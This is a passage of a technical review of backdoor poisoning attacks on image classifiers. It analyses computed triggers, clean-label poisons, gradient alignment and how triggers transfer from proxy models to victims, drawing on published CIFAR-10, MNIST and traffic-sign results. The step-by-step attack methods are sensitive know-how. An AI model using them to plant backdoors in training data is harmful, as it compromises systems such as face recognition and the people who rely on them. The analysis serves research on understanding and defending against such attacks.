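Let $u = 0.5$. A triggered frog starts with a score of −1.47 instead of −2.94, so the victim model needs to learn a weight only half as large for the backdoor to work. But the trigger also raises the model's confidence in the label "bird" on the poisoned images, which shrinks the gradient. The table applies the formula above to both kinds of poison.

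| Poison | Initial push, $u=0$ | Initial push, $u=0.5$ | Training needed, $u=0$ | Training needed, $u=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog labelled "bird" | 0.95 | 0.81 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Bird labelled "bird" | 0.05 | 0.012 | 345 | 280 |

The head start outweighs the smaller gradient in both cases, but it saves 42% of the training for dirty-label poisons and only 19% for clean-label ones. The flaw therefore helps the attacker less with clean-label poisons, where the attacker needs more help. At $u = 1$ the triggered frog is already on the boundary without any poisoning, so a high ASR is mostly due to the UAP.

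A computed trigger can also help without shrinking the gradient at the start. In a deep network, $t$ stands for how strongly the internal features respond to the trigger, which can vary between patterns. One step changes $b$ by $\eta(1-p)t$, and so changes the score of a triggered image by $\eta(1-p)t^2$. If the network responds twice as strongly to a UAP as to an arbitrary pattern of the same size, it learns the UAP four times as fast at first. This may be closer to what Xia and colleagues mean, but it concerns the network's features rather than its existing errors.

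*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis of poisoning in regularised linear and generalised linear classifiers, including the logistic model, supports parts of this picture and complicates others. In these classifiers, attack success rises with trigger strength only up to a point, after which large triggers push the loss into its tail, where $1-p$ is close to zero. ResNet-18 networks showed the same qualitative pattern. The analysis also finds that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least. The objective for a UAP does not include this variance, but a classifier may well put large weights on low-variance directions, in which case a UAP would partly follow them.

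*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a linear model with one whose neuron can also learn a new, quadratic feature. In one setting, the feature-learning model exceeded 50% ASR with roughly a tenth of the poisons the linear model needed, at the same clean accuracy of about 93%. In the feature-learning model, the poisons themselves create a detector for the trigger. If this also happens in real networks, implanting a new flaw takes fewer poisons than the logistic model suggests, and Xia and colleagues' contrast between new and existing flaws is somewhat weaker.

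### Entangled features

The logistic model keeps its two features separate, but a deep network may not. Li and colleagues argue that networks use every available feature to classify a poisoned image, so the trigger's features become entangled with those of the underlying image. The backdoor then works less well on test images whose clean features differ from those of the poisoned images.

Even the gradient above shows a simple form of this, since a poisoned image updates the weight of every feature it contains. A victim model that can combine features might learn "frog with trigger means bird" instead of "trigger means bird". If all the poisoned images show frogs, nothing in the training data rules this out.

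The evidence consists of three observations, mostly from VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues compared attacks that used 1,000 poisoned images each. The attack worked best with images from all classes, less well with mislabelled images from one other class, and worst with correctly labelled images from the target class. They explain the last result by competition between the trigger and the features of the target class. If the target class is fish, for example, thousands of clean fish images already carry that label, so the fish features in the poisoned images make it harder for the network to learn the trigger.

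The factor $1-p$ already predicts the poor result for clean labels, without entanglement. The difference between using images from one class and from many is better evidence for entanglement. Almost all the labels are wrong in both cases, so $1-p$ is similar and the logistic model does not explain the gap, while entanglement does. But a mixture of classes also exposes the victim model to the trigger against more varied backgrounds, and a ranking of three attacks is not enough to determine how much each factor contributes. Li and colleagues also say that the clean features do not affect the activation of the trigger's features in the single-class dirty-label attack, which is hard to reconcile with blaming entanglement for that attack's weakness.

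They also point to the difference between BadNets and Blended. The two triggers performed about equally well without restrictions on the attacker, but BadNets was clearly better when the attacker had fewer images, fewer classes or images from another source. They reason that the Blended trigger, being a picture, shares more features with ordinary images than BadNets' small patch does. This is plausible, but the triggers also differ in how many pixels they change and by how much. Testing the explanation would require triggers of the same size and strength that differ only in how closely they resemble natural images.

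The remaining evidence comes from Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most influence a network's answer. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with BadNets poisons and found very different heat maps for images carrying the same patch. If the network relied only on the patch, the maps should highlight the same corner each time. However, a heat map shows where the influential pixels are, not which features the network computes from them. In 2024, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10 in *COMBAT*, and their heat maps clearly highlighted the patch. The maps may therefore depend on the dataset, the network or the choice of examples.

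An experiment that changes the features gives stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. Li and colleagues added a separate perturbation of up to 8/255 to each poison so that CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, gave the same score to every class. They report that erasing the clean features this way made existing triggers more efficient. For correctly labelled birds, the logistic model also predicts an improvement, because $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and the push grows tenfold. For mislabelled frogs, it predicts a loss, because erasing the frog raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and nearly halves the push. An improvement with mislabelled images would therefore be the best evidence for entanglement, since simple competition can't explain it.

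### Universal perturbations with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning is the hardest setting for the attacker, and Lederer and colleagues measured how well a UAP works there on its own. They computed a perturbation to make a clean proxy model classify images of one source class as one target class. They then added it to correctly labelled images of the target class and trained a victim model with the same architecture as the proxy. Their ASR counts only triggered test images from the source class, so it doesn't measure the trigger's effect on the other eight classes of CIFAR-10.

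The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set), a perturbation budget of 16/255, and 24 randomly chosen pairs of classes. The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used 600 poisoned images, a budget of 64/255, and all 90 pairs. The mean attack success rate was 82.43% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 78.72% for a small network on MNIST. When the labels of the poisoned images are also changed, the same type of trigger reaches 96% to 100% on CIFAR-10.

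The attack nearly failed for some pairs of MNIST digits, although the average doesn't show it. The ASR was 24.65% from source 3 to target 1, and 26.53% from 0 to 4. Lederer and colleagues suggest that in these cases the clean features are so easy to learn that the victim model can ignore the trigger. In the toy model, this means $p$ gets close to 1 before $b$ has grown. A handwritten 1 is a very simple shape, which fits this explanation, but they did not measure how quickly the network learned each digit. The trigger may also have been weak to begin with for these pairs. In later experiments, Lederer and colleagues noticed that attacks succeeded more often when the UAP worked well on the proxy.

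### Gradient alignment

To make success less dependent on the pair of classes, Lederer and colleagues also changed the poisoned images, using a technique from an earlier attack called Sleeper Agent. The attacker would like the victim to minimise the loss

$$L_a(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f(x_m+\delta_t;\theta),\,k\big)$$

where the $x_m$ are images of the source class, $\delta_t$ is the trigger and $k$ is the target class. With clean labels, none of these images appear in the training set. On the $N$ poisons, the victim minimises a different loss:

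$$L_v(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_n+\delta_p^{(n)};\theta),\,k\big)$$

Here the $x_n$ are real images of the target class and each has its own perturbation $\delta_p^{(n)}$. If the victim takes a small step of size $\eta$ to lower $L_v$, the attacker's loss changes by about

$$-\eta\;\nabla_\theta L_a \cdot \nabla_\theta L_v$$

The attacker's loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, even though the victim never sees a triggered image of the source class. The attacker therefore adjusts the perturbations $\delta_p^{(n)}$ to minimise one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

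$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_v \cdot \nabla_\theta L_a}{\|\nabla_\theta L_v\|\;\|\nabla_\theta L_a\|}$$

The computation uses the proxy's parameters in place of the victim's. It initializes every poison's perturbation to the trigger and keeps each perturbation within the budget. The trigger at test time is still the same UAP for every image, but the perturbations in the training set now differ between images.

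In the toy model, the victim must lower $a$ or raise $b$ to classify a triggered frog as a "bird", so the attacker wants the weights $(a, b)$ to move in the direction $(-1, 1)$. An ordinary clean-label poison, with $c = 1$ and $t = 1$, moves them in the perpendicular direction $(1, 1)$. It raises $a$ and $b$ equally, and the two changes cancel out on a triggered frog. Alignment has to correct this. If the attacker alters the bird so that its clean feature drops to 0.5, the poison's direction becomes $(0.5, 1)$ and its cosine with the attacker's direction rises from 0 to 0.32. At $c = 0$ the cosine is 0.71. Alignment therefore leads the attacker to weaken the clean features, much as Turner and colleagues did deliberately, though in a deep network it can also change the image in ways that have no counterpart in a model with two weights.

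The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so a perfectly aligned poison can still have almost no effect if $1-p$ is tiny. This may be why it helps to poison the images with the largest gradients, as Lederer and colleagues did. Their method also aligns the gradients only at the parameters of a fully trained proxy. A victim model passes through many other parameters during training, where the same perturbations may not align the gradients. Sleeper Agent addresses this by retraining the proxy several times and using several proxies, which Lederer and colleagues avoided because of the computation required.

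| Victim model | ASR, UAP trigger only | ASR, with gradient alignment | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.43% | 90.65% | 83.78% → 83.69% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.51% | 86.18% → 85.87% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.11% | 98.52% | 82.32% → 82.22% |
| Small network, MNIST | 78.72% | 97.03% | 98.08% → 98.08% |

Alignment raised the ASR by 18 percentage points on MNIST and by 5 on average on CIFAR-10, where two of the three networks had little room for improvement. Most of the weak MNIST pairs must have improved, since a mean of 97.03% over 90 pairs allows at most three with an ASR of 25% or lower.

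The CIFAR-10 victims had a clean accuracy of only 82% to 86%, while the ResNet-18 networks of Li and colleagues reached about 93%. A less accurate model generally gives the true class a lower probability, which makes it easier for the trigger to change the prediction, so a better-trained victim might resist these attacks more. The MNIST budget of 64 levels was also large. It is a quarter of the range from black to white, and a change of that size is easy to see against the plain background of a handwritten digit.

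### When a clean-label trigger should work in theory

Gradient alignment is a heuristic, with no guarantee that the victim model will learn the backdoor. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved a bound on how often such a backdoor fails. Roughly, the failure rate is at most a constant times the victim's loss on the poisoned training set, divided by the share of the target class that the attacker poisoned, plus some error terms. These terms are small if the trigger meets three conditions:

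- A network trained on clean data gives a low probability to the target class when it sees target-class images with the trigger.
- The trigger is similar for images of all classes.
- The trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that it makes poisoned images easy to separate from clean ones. The part of the victim model's answer that comes from the poisoning should then be about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on an image.

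A UAP meets the condition on similarity perfectly, but a targeted UAP tends to violate the condition on clean networks. It is designed to raise the probability of "bird", and it usually does so on birds as well as on frogs. This makes $1-p$ small for the birds, which shrinks the gradient, whereas a trigger that makes birds hard to recognise keeps $1-p$ large. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theory doesn't guarantee that targeted UAPs will succeed or predict that they will fail. Lederer and colleagues found that they often succeed.

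Yu and colleagues tested their conditions on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, poisoning 1% of the training set. They generated their universal perturbation following the original, untargeted method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The ASRs include test images that belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

| Trigger | ASR, budget 16/255 | ASR, budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
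| Random noise, the same for all images | 12% | 99% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 51% | 92% |
| Adversarial perturbation for each image | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut noise | 30% | 93% |
| Adversarial and shortcut noise combined | 93% | 99% |

The universal perturbation worked far better than random noise at the smaller budget, where the noise had almost no effect, but slightly worse at the larger one. So computing the trigger on a proxy helps when the trigger must be faint, but the advantage can vanish when it can be stronger. The best trigger at 16/255 was the combination that Yu and colleagues designed to meet all three conditions, with shortcut noise in one corner and adversarial noise everywhere else. They compute the adversarial part separately for each image, so the trigger isn't a universal perturbation.

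The results fit the theory only loosely. At 32/255, the universal perturbation disrupted a clean network much more than random noise did and scored equally well on the other two conditions, yet its ASR was seven points lower than the noise's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are complicated and that the bound does not account for how training proceeds. The logistic model, by contrast, describes only the training of two weights.

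### Training the trigger and the proxy together

A proxy trained only on clean images differs from the victim, which also learns from poisoned ones. Ideally, the attacker would design the trigger for the poisoned model, but poisoning the model requires a trigger. Huynh and colleagues address this by alternately training a proxy and a second network that generates triggers. One step updates the proxy on a batch in which some target-class images carry the current trigger, as in the victim's training. The next step updates the generator so that its triggers make the proxy classify images of every class as the target class.

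The generator produces a trigger for each input image, so the trigger, unlike a UAP, is not input-agnostic. On CIFAR-10, the attack had an ASR of 97.73% with a budget of 10/255 and correct labels. It poisoned 5% of the training set, which is half of the target class. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the alternating proxy with a fixed, clean one, the ASR was lower, particularly when the trigger had to be small.

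Early versions of the generator tended to produce something close to a targeted UAP, which fooled victim models whether or not anyone had poisoned them. To prevent this, Huynh and colleagues added a penalty based on a separate clean classifier, which must still recognise the true class of a triggered image. This in effect barred the generator from using the kind of existing flaw that Xia and colleagues recommend.

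| Victim model | No penalty, clean training data | No penalty, 5% poisoned | Penalty, clean training data | Penalty, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 91.29% | 94.72% | 6.60% | 97.73% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.54% | 93.91% | 13.66% | 98.70% |
| VGG13 | 79.81% | 93.17% | 4.61% | 97.10% |

Without the penalty, poisoning raised the ASR only 1 to 13 percentage points above its level on clean-trained models. With the penalty, the trigger had little effect on clean-trained models, but the ASR after poisoning was higher on all three. A successful clean-label backdoor therefore does not need a trigger that already fools clean models. But these experiments used 2,500 poisons, and Xia and colleagues' argument matters most when the attacker has only a few.

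With 25 poisons, Huynh and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 72.31%, compared with 47.86% for Narcissus. They raised the perturbation budget to 16/255 for that test. The success rates without poisoning in the table are for the smaller budget, so some of the 72.31% may be due to the stronger perturbation alone.

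## Transfer from the proxy model to the victim model

Any attacker who computes a trigger faces the circular problem that Huynh and colleagues tried to solve. The victim's parameters will depend on the poisoned data, and so on the trigger itself. Let $\Theta(\delta)$ be the parameters the victim would reach by training on data poisoned with $\delta$. The ideal trigger solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{x \in D'} L\big(f(x+\delta;\,\Theta(\delta)),\,k\big)$$

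Here $\delta$ appears in both the test image and the data used to train the parameters. To compute the full gradient, the attacker would have to differentiate through the victim's entire training run. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) face the same problem in *Sleeper Agent* when they compute perturbations for poisoned images, and they call differentiating through training intractable for deep networks.

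Attackers usually replace $\Theta(\delta)$ with the parameters of a proxy model already trained on clean data, so that they can compute all the gradients on a model they hold. The proxy may differ from the victim in architecture and training data. Even if both are the same, the two models end up with different parameters when training starts from different random initializations.

### Directions that both models respond to

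The two-class linear classifier shows how much the models need to have in common. An attacker whose proxy has weights $w_P$ chooses $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_P)$. On a victim with weights $w_V$, this trigger shifts the score by

$$w_V^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i w_{V,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{P,i})$$

Suppose all the victim's weights have size $m$, and their signs match the proxy's at a fraction $q$ of the $n$ pixel values. The shift is then $\epsilon m n\,(2q-1)$. In the earlier CIFAR example, a perfect copy of the victim would give the full shift of 0.96. The shift falls to half of that at 75% agreement and to zero at 50%. But even 55% agreement gives a shift of about 0.1, more than five times the typical effect of random signs. The proxy can therefore differ considerably from the victim, as long as both respond to some of the same directions in image space.

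Training on poisoned images then strengthens the victim's response to the trigger. When a linear victim takes a step on a poisoned image, it adds $\eta(1-p)(x+\delta)$ to its weights, with $\eta$ and $p$ as in the toy model. The $\delta$ term raises the trigger's score shift by $\eta(1-p)\|\delta\|_2^2$. Every pattern that uses the full budget at every pixel value has the same $\|\delta\|_2^2$, so at a given $p$ a linear victim learns a random pattern as fast as a computed one, and the computed pattern's only advantage is a head start. A deep network might also learn the computed pattern faster.

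Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the early evidence on how well universal perturbations transfer between real networks. Liao and colleagues cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues as evidence that these perturbations generalise well across networks, while Lederer and colleagues cite the same work to warn that transfer isn't completely reliable. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, expected models with the same task and training data to share weaknesses, but found that triggers computed on a proxy often failed on the target model even when they fooled the proxy.

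### Traffic signs with less and less knowledge

In their 2018 traffic-sign experiments, with five pairs of classes and a perturbation budget of 10 levels, Liao and colleagues also measured how much less effective the attack is when the attacker knows less. In one set, the victim model was trained from scratch and the attacker did not know its architecture. The proxy was a version of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. The victim was a different small convolutional network, but its first two convolutional layers had the same layout as the proxy's, so the two models were similar.

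When the attacker was assumed to know the victim's training data, the proxy was trained on that same set of about 235,000 images. Otherwise it was trained on 23,520 images held out from the victim. Liao and colleagues enlarged the collection sixfold with rotated, scaled and shifted copies before splitting it. Unless they kept all the copies of a photograph together, some of the "unknown" images were near-duplicates of images in the victim's training set.

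| Poisons | Computed trigger, data known | Computed trigger, data unknown | Fixed pattern, data known | Fixed pattern, data unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.84% | 88.13% | 72.14% | 22.02% |
| 6,000 | 96.58% | 90.61% | 62.86% | 48.02% |
| 8,000 | 97.15% | 89.13% | 93.21% | 54.48% |
| 10,000 | 97.64% | 91.6% | 88.22% | 50.85% |

(The text of Liao and colleagues puts the fixed pattern below 90% throughout, but their own table has the one exception shown here.)

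The computed trigger lost 6 to 8 percentage points when the attacker had no access to the victim's data. The proxy had a tenth as many images to learn from, which may explain some of this loss, but the fixed pattern, which is made without a proxy, lost 15 to 50 points. Without the victim's data, the attacker also had to make the poisons from the small held-out set. Making 10,000 different poisons from each of five source classes would take 50,000 images, more than twice as many as the set contained, so many of the poisons must have been repeats. Liao and colleagues attribute the fixed pattern's losses to the lack of variety among the poisons, and the same shortage could account for some or all of the computed trigger's smaller loss.

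In Liao and colleagues' other experiments, the victim had already trained a model on half of the data and was updating it with the rest. An attacker who knew this model could compute the trigger on it directly. Liao and colleagues added 4, 6, 8 or 10 poisons to each batch of 128 images and measured the results after 250 batches. The means below are taken over those four amounts of poison.

| | Victim's model known | Victim's model unknown |
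|---|---|---|
| Victim's data known | 95.4% (range 94.0–96.0%) | 89.5% (range 86.4–92.8%) |
| Victim's data unknown | 91.8% (range 84.9–95.2%) | 90.1% (range 85.1–93.1%) |

Liao and colleagues conclude that knowing the model makes no significant difference to the computed trigger. In these means, knowing the model gives an advantage of about 6 points to an attacker who also has the data and about 2 points to one who doesn't. Knowing only the data gives no advantage. Each mean covers only five pairs of classes, so none of these differences is reliable, except perhaps the advantage of knowing both the model and the data.

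Liao and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2018 paper that the ASR exceeds 90% with an injection rate of around 1%, even when the attacker knows neither the data nor the model, but their results do not quite support this. When the victim trained from scratch, an attacker with neither kind of knowledge first exceeded 90% with 6,000 poisons, which is 2.8% of the victim's clean images. For the updating case, they report an ASR of 90.03% with six poisons per batch, and give the injection rate as 1.4%. That rate matches 1,500 poisons divided by the 105,867 images set aside for the update. However, the model had processed only 250 batches of 128, or about 32,000 images, when they measured the ASR, so poisons made up between 4% and 5% of the images it had processed.

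### Proxies with a different architecture

Lederer and colleagues varied the architecture more widely in 2023. They made the trigger and the poisons on each of three common image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2, and then trained each of the other two as the victim. They again used gradient alignment, with the same number of poisons, budget and class pairs as in their other CIFAR-10 experiments.

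| Proxy model | Victim ResNet-18 | Victim VGG11 | Victim MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.85% | 81.60% | 90.92% |
| VGG11 | 76.97% | 97.86% | 95.56% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.44% | 77.53% | 97.91% |

(The figures for matching architectures come from a version of *Silent Killer* in which the poisons' perturbations start from random noise. They are within a percentage point of the averages for the version in which the perturbations start from the trigger.)

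For each victim, a proxy with the same architecture gave the best result, though sometimes by a small margin. A MobileNetV2 victim was almost as easy to attack with a VGG11 proxy as with a MobileNetV2 proxy. Transfer between two architectures can also be much weaker in one direction than in the other. Poisons made on ResNet-18 had an ASR of 90.92% on MobileNetV2, while poisons made on MobileNetV2 had an ASR of only 32.44% on ResNet-18. The similarity between the two networks cannot explain this difference by itself, because it is the same in both directions. ResNet-18 was the harder victim for both of the other proxies, and MobileNetV2 was the worse proxy for both of the other victims, so the 32.44% reflects both a weak proxy and a resistant victim.

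Results also varied widely between classes. For a VGG11 proxy and a ResNet-18 victim, the mean over the 24 pairs was 76.97%, with a standard deviation of 20.67 points. An attacker interested in one particular pair could do much better or much worse than the average in the table.

All of these attackers had the victim's training set. Lederer and colleagues made this assumption to compare their results with those of Souri and colleagues, and they mention only preliminary results with other data from the same distribution. The grid therefore tests what happens when the attacker knows the data but not the architecture. *Narcissus* (2022) relaxes the assumption about data and requires only representative examples of the target class.

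How well a trigger fools the proxy may help predict which proxies will work. Lederer and colleagues tested a variant of their attack that replaces the faint perturbation with an optimised patch of 8 × 8 pixels. When the proxy and victim had the same architecture, the patch had an ASR of 95.92% on ResNet-18 and 97.35% on VGG11, but only 41.68% on MobileNetV2. They looked into the low figure and found that the attack's overall success was "highly correlated" with how well the trigger had fooled the proxy. They suggest that a better method of computing the trigger would help on MobileNetV2.

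The correlation has at least two possible explanations. A trigger that exploits strong features of the proxy may be easier for a similar victim to learn. Or the trigger may make the victim misclassify inputs even without the poisons, which would also raise the ASR. Success on one architecture does not guarantee success on another. Full-size perturbations made on MobileNetV2 had an ASR of 97.91% on MobileNetV2 victims, but MobileNetV2 proxies gave the worst transfer in the grid.

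### Several proxies and repeated training

*Sleeper Agent* deals more directly with how a clean proxy differs from the victim. Its trigger is an arbitrary coloured patch, so the attacker uses the proxy only to compute a faint perturbation for each poisoned image, by gradient alignment. In the basic version, the attacker optimises these perturbations for 250 steps with the proxy's parameters fixed. Souri and colleagues noticed that the perturbations may then overfit to a model trained on clean data, whereas the victim will train on poisoned data.

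Souri and colleagues interrupt the optimisation to retrain the proxy on the current poisons, then continue from the new parameters. They did this four times, at even intervals, in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, and report that retraining often raised the attack success rate by more than 20%. With 500 poisons and a victim of the same architecture as the proxy, the success rate was 85.27% on ResNet-18, 72.92% on MobileNetV2 and 75.15% on VGG11. Lederer and colleagues ran their own implementation without retraining or multiple proxies, and got 57.42%, 15.00% and 25.25% for the same architectures. Some of that gap may come from the implementation, since their ResNet-18 networks had a clean accuracy of about 84%, compared with 92% for those of Souri and colleagues.

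If the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, they can also align the gradients on several different proxies at once. A perturbation that depends on a peculiarity of one network then gains little, just as a universal perturbation gains little from a change that helps on only one image.

According to Lederer and colleagues, Sleeper Agent with a single ResNet-18 proxy had an ASR of 29.10% on MobileNetV2 and 31.96% on VGG11, even with retraining. Their own attack reached 90.92% and 81.60% with the same proxy architecture and no retraining. They add that Sleeper Agent stays below these results even with an ensemble of four architectures. One likely reason is that gradient alignment depends heavily on the proxy's parameters. It compares two vectors with one entry per proxy parameter, and a victim with another architecture has different parameters. A UAP, by contrast, is a pattern in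 the image, so any classifier that accepts images of that size can respond to it.

But the comparison also favours the UAP for a reason unrelated to poisoning. Unlike an arbitrary patch, Lederer and colleagues' trigger tends to push images toward the target class, so it may shift a victim's predictions that way even if the victim was trained only on clean data.

### How much of the success is due to poisoning

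To separate the two effects, let $\mathrm{ASR}(n)$ be the success rate of a trigger on a victim model trained with $n$ poisoned images, so that $\mathrm{ASR}(0)$ is its success without poisoning. The contribution of the poisoning is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(n) - \mathrm{ASR}(0)$$

Both terms refer to the victim's architecture and training procedure. Testing the trigger on the proxy instead would normally overestimate the baseline, because the attacker fitted the trigger to that model.

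A UAP can have a high $\mathrm{ASR}(0)$ because the attacker computed it to fool a clean model, and a clean victim shares some of the proxy's directions. Lederer and colleagues measured this baseline with a proxy of the same architecture as the victim:

| Victim model | ASR(0) | ASR(500) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46.07% | 89.85% | 43.78 points |
| VGG11 | 74.47% | 97.86% | 23.39 points |
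| MobileNetV2 | 55.84% | 97.91% | 42.07 points |

On VGG11, the trigger had about three quarters of its final success rate before any poisoning. Poisoning can't raise the success rate above 100%, so a small increase from a high baseline doesn't mean that it works badly. Poisoning closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and 100% on VGG11, compared with 81% on ResNet-18 and 95% on MobileNetV2.

The standard deviation of the baselines between runs was about 20 points on all three networks, and poisoning reduced this to between 2 and 7 points. So the poisons mainly helped where the UAP alone was weak, and made the attack much more dependable.

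Lederer and colleagues also plotted the ASR for 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 poisons, with dotted lines showing the ASR of the same triggers without poisoning. They call the attack successful with as few as 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set. Judging this claim requires the dotted lines, because an ASR of 75% would be 29 points above the average baseline on ResNet-18, but on VGG11 it would mean that the poisons had almost no effect.

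The grid of architectures has no baselines from clean victims. Triggers made on MobileNetV2 had an ASR of 77.53% on poisoned VGG11 victims, but without their ASR on clean VGG11 victims, we cannot tell how much of that came from the poisons. The average baselines with matching proxies cannot be used instead, because they were measured with different triggers.

In an appendix, Liao and colleagues report the same measurement for the traffic signs. Without poisoning, their computed triggers succeeded on 1.6% of test images with a budget of 10 levels, 28.38% with 20, 74.68% with 30 and 90.76% with 40. They do not say which model they used for this measurement. At 10 levels, then, practically all the success in their main experiments came from the poisons. Poisoning let the attacker reach an ASR of about 90% with a quarter of the pixel change the trigger needed on its own.

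Several differences may explain the contrast with Lederer and colleagues, whose baselines start at 46%. Their budget was larger, at 16 levels, and CIFAR-10 has 10 classes instead of 43. They also kept optimising the trigger to lower the loss toward the target class, while Liao and colleagues only brought images closer to the boundary.

A proxy can be useful even when $\mathrm{ASR}(0)$ is low. In the toy model with birds and frogs, a trigger that moves every frog halfway to the boundary has a success rate of zero without poisoning, yet it cuts the training needed with mislabelled poisons by 42%. The same could be true of Liao and colleagues' triggers, which rarely worked before poisoning but beat the fixed pattern after it, although they also changed more pixels. The difference $\mathrm{ASR}(n) - \mathrm{ASR}(0)$ measures what poisoning adds to a given trigger. Measuring what the proxy adds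 requires comparing a computed trigger with an equally strong arbitrary one at the same $n$.

Three of the main studies of computed triggers (Liao et al., Lederer et al., and Huynh et al.) report the trigger's success rate without poisoning. Zhao et al. leave it out of their tables.

### Triggers for victims that nobody has poisoned

If a trigger computed on proxies works well enough, the attacker does not need to poison the training data. Ge and colleagues presented such an attack, CleanSheet, at USENIX Security 2024. Their attacker knows at least part of the victim's training data but changes none of it, and has no access to the victim model. Every success rate they report is an $\mathrm{ASR}(0)$ in the notation above.

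The attacker applies the trigger with a mask, like a BadNets patch, but optimises both the pattern and the mask to lower the loss toward the target class. The optimisation also penalises large masks. It does not limit the change to each pixel to a small ε, so the trigger is more conspicuous than the perturbations of Liao and colleagues or Lederer and colleagues. In a survey of 20 volunteers, up to about 86% noticed the triggers, although many took them for a watermark or poor image quality.

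Ge and colleagues think this freedom helps the trigger transfer. They argue that a tight limit forces a UAP to use faint features peculiar to the proxy, whereas a stronger trigger can use the features that any good classifier uses to recognise the class, such as the ears, tusks and trunk of an elephant. Their triggers do contain some visible features of the target class. When they tried two established UAP attacks on CIFAR-10 models that they had not used as proxies, the average ASRs were only 30.09% and 37.98%. However, CleanSheet differs from these attacks in the unusual way it trains its proxies as well as in its limit on the trigger.

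It uses four proxies: two ResNets, a VGG-16 and a MobileNetV2. After each pass through the data, the most accurate proxy becomes the "teacher", and the others learn from its predicted probabilities as well as from the correct labels. This is a form of knowledge distillation, which is supposed to make the proxies less prone to overfitting. The attacker updates the trigger while the proxies are still training. In each round, the attacker passes the trigger from one proxy to the next, adjusting it on each, and then averages the adjusted versions. This fits the trigger to many versions of four networks, much as the retraining in *Sleeper Agent* prevents the poisons from fitting one set of parameters.

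Ge and colleagues removed these components in turn and tested the resulting triggers on clean CIFAR-10 models:

| How the attacker made the trigger | ResNet-44 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 53.22% | 42.82% | 46.89% | 24.63% |
| Distillation only | 80.27% | 82.59% | 79.54% | 59.08% |
| Passing the trigger between proxies only | 89.44% | 88.82% | 81.62% | 52.15% |
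| Both | 99.06% | 99.37% | 96.62% | 93.41% |

ShuffleNetV2 is the only one of these victims with no proxy from its own family, and it had the lowest ASR in every row. The full method reduced its gap with the other victims from at least 18 points to as little as 3.

When the attacker knew all the training data, the average ASR was 98.7% over 18 CIFAR-10 models, 97.5% over 18 CIFAR-100 models and 91.8% over 14 models for German traffic signs. The last figure is slightly higher than Liao and colleagues achieved on traffic signs with 6,000 poisoned samples and no access to the data, though with a far more visible trigger.

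The attack was harder on ImageNet, where Ge and colleagues trained the proxies on the first 100 of the 1,000 classes. They report an average ASR of 70.3%, but this counts an attack as successful if the target class is among the model's five most likely predictions. By the usual definition, which counts only the top prediction, the ASR averages about 43% across the 15 networks and ranges from 14.84% to 59.50%. When the attacker could use the victim model itself, the ASR for the top prediction rose from 53.82% to 98.56% on one ResNet. The optimisation can evidently find a trigger that makes a clean ImageNet model predict the target class almost every time, and most of the shortfall comes from having to find it on other models.

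Tao, Cheng and colleagues likewise found that backdoors an attacker can use without poisoning are widespread in models trained normally on clean data. This limits what a victim who discovers poisoned images can achieve by removing them. Retraining without the poisons would remove the difference $\mathrm{ASR}(n) - \mathrm{ASR}(0)$, but in Lederer and colleagues' experiments the same trigger would still fool a clean VGG11 on about three in four source-class images.

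## Proxy models trained on other data

Most of the proxies described so far learned from the victim's own training images, which a real attacker would rarely have. *Narcissus* (Yi Zeng, Minzhou Pan and colleagues) gives the example of a face-recognition system trained on photographs from many users. A malicious user can doctor photographs of their own face, but has no access to anybody else's and may not know who else the system will learn to recognise.

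Li and colleagues describe a victim who adds images from several public sources to a small private collection. An attacker who controls one of those sources might have too few images, images from only some of the classes, or images from a different domain. For example, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain cars, but their photographs look quite different. Any of these limitations can weaken both the proxy and the poisoned images. A proxy trained on only a few hundred images will be inaccurate, and training on a single class doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes that class from others.

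Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by training a proxy on similar public images. Li and colleagues use an existing general model and train nothing themselves.

### A trigger computed from the target class alone

The attacker in *Narcissus* has some images of the target class and knows roughly what the victim's model is for. With that knowledge, the attacker can collect public images for a similar task, even if they show other classes. According to the 2022 abstract, the attack relies only on representative examples from the target class. The version published at the security conference CCS in November 2023 also lists "public out-of-distribution data", which is a fairer description.

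The attacker computes the trigger by solving

$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{x \in D_k} L(f_P(x+\delta),\, k)$$

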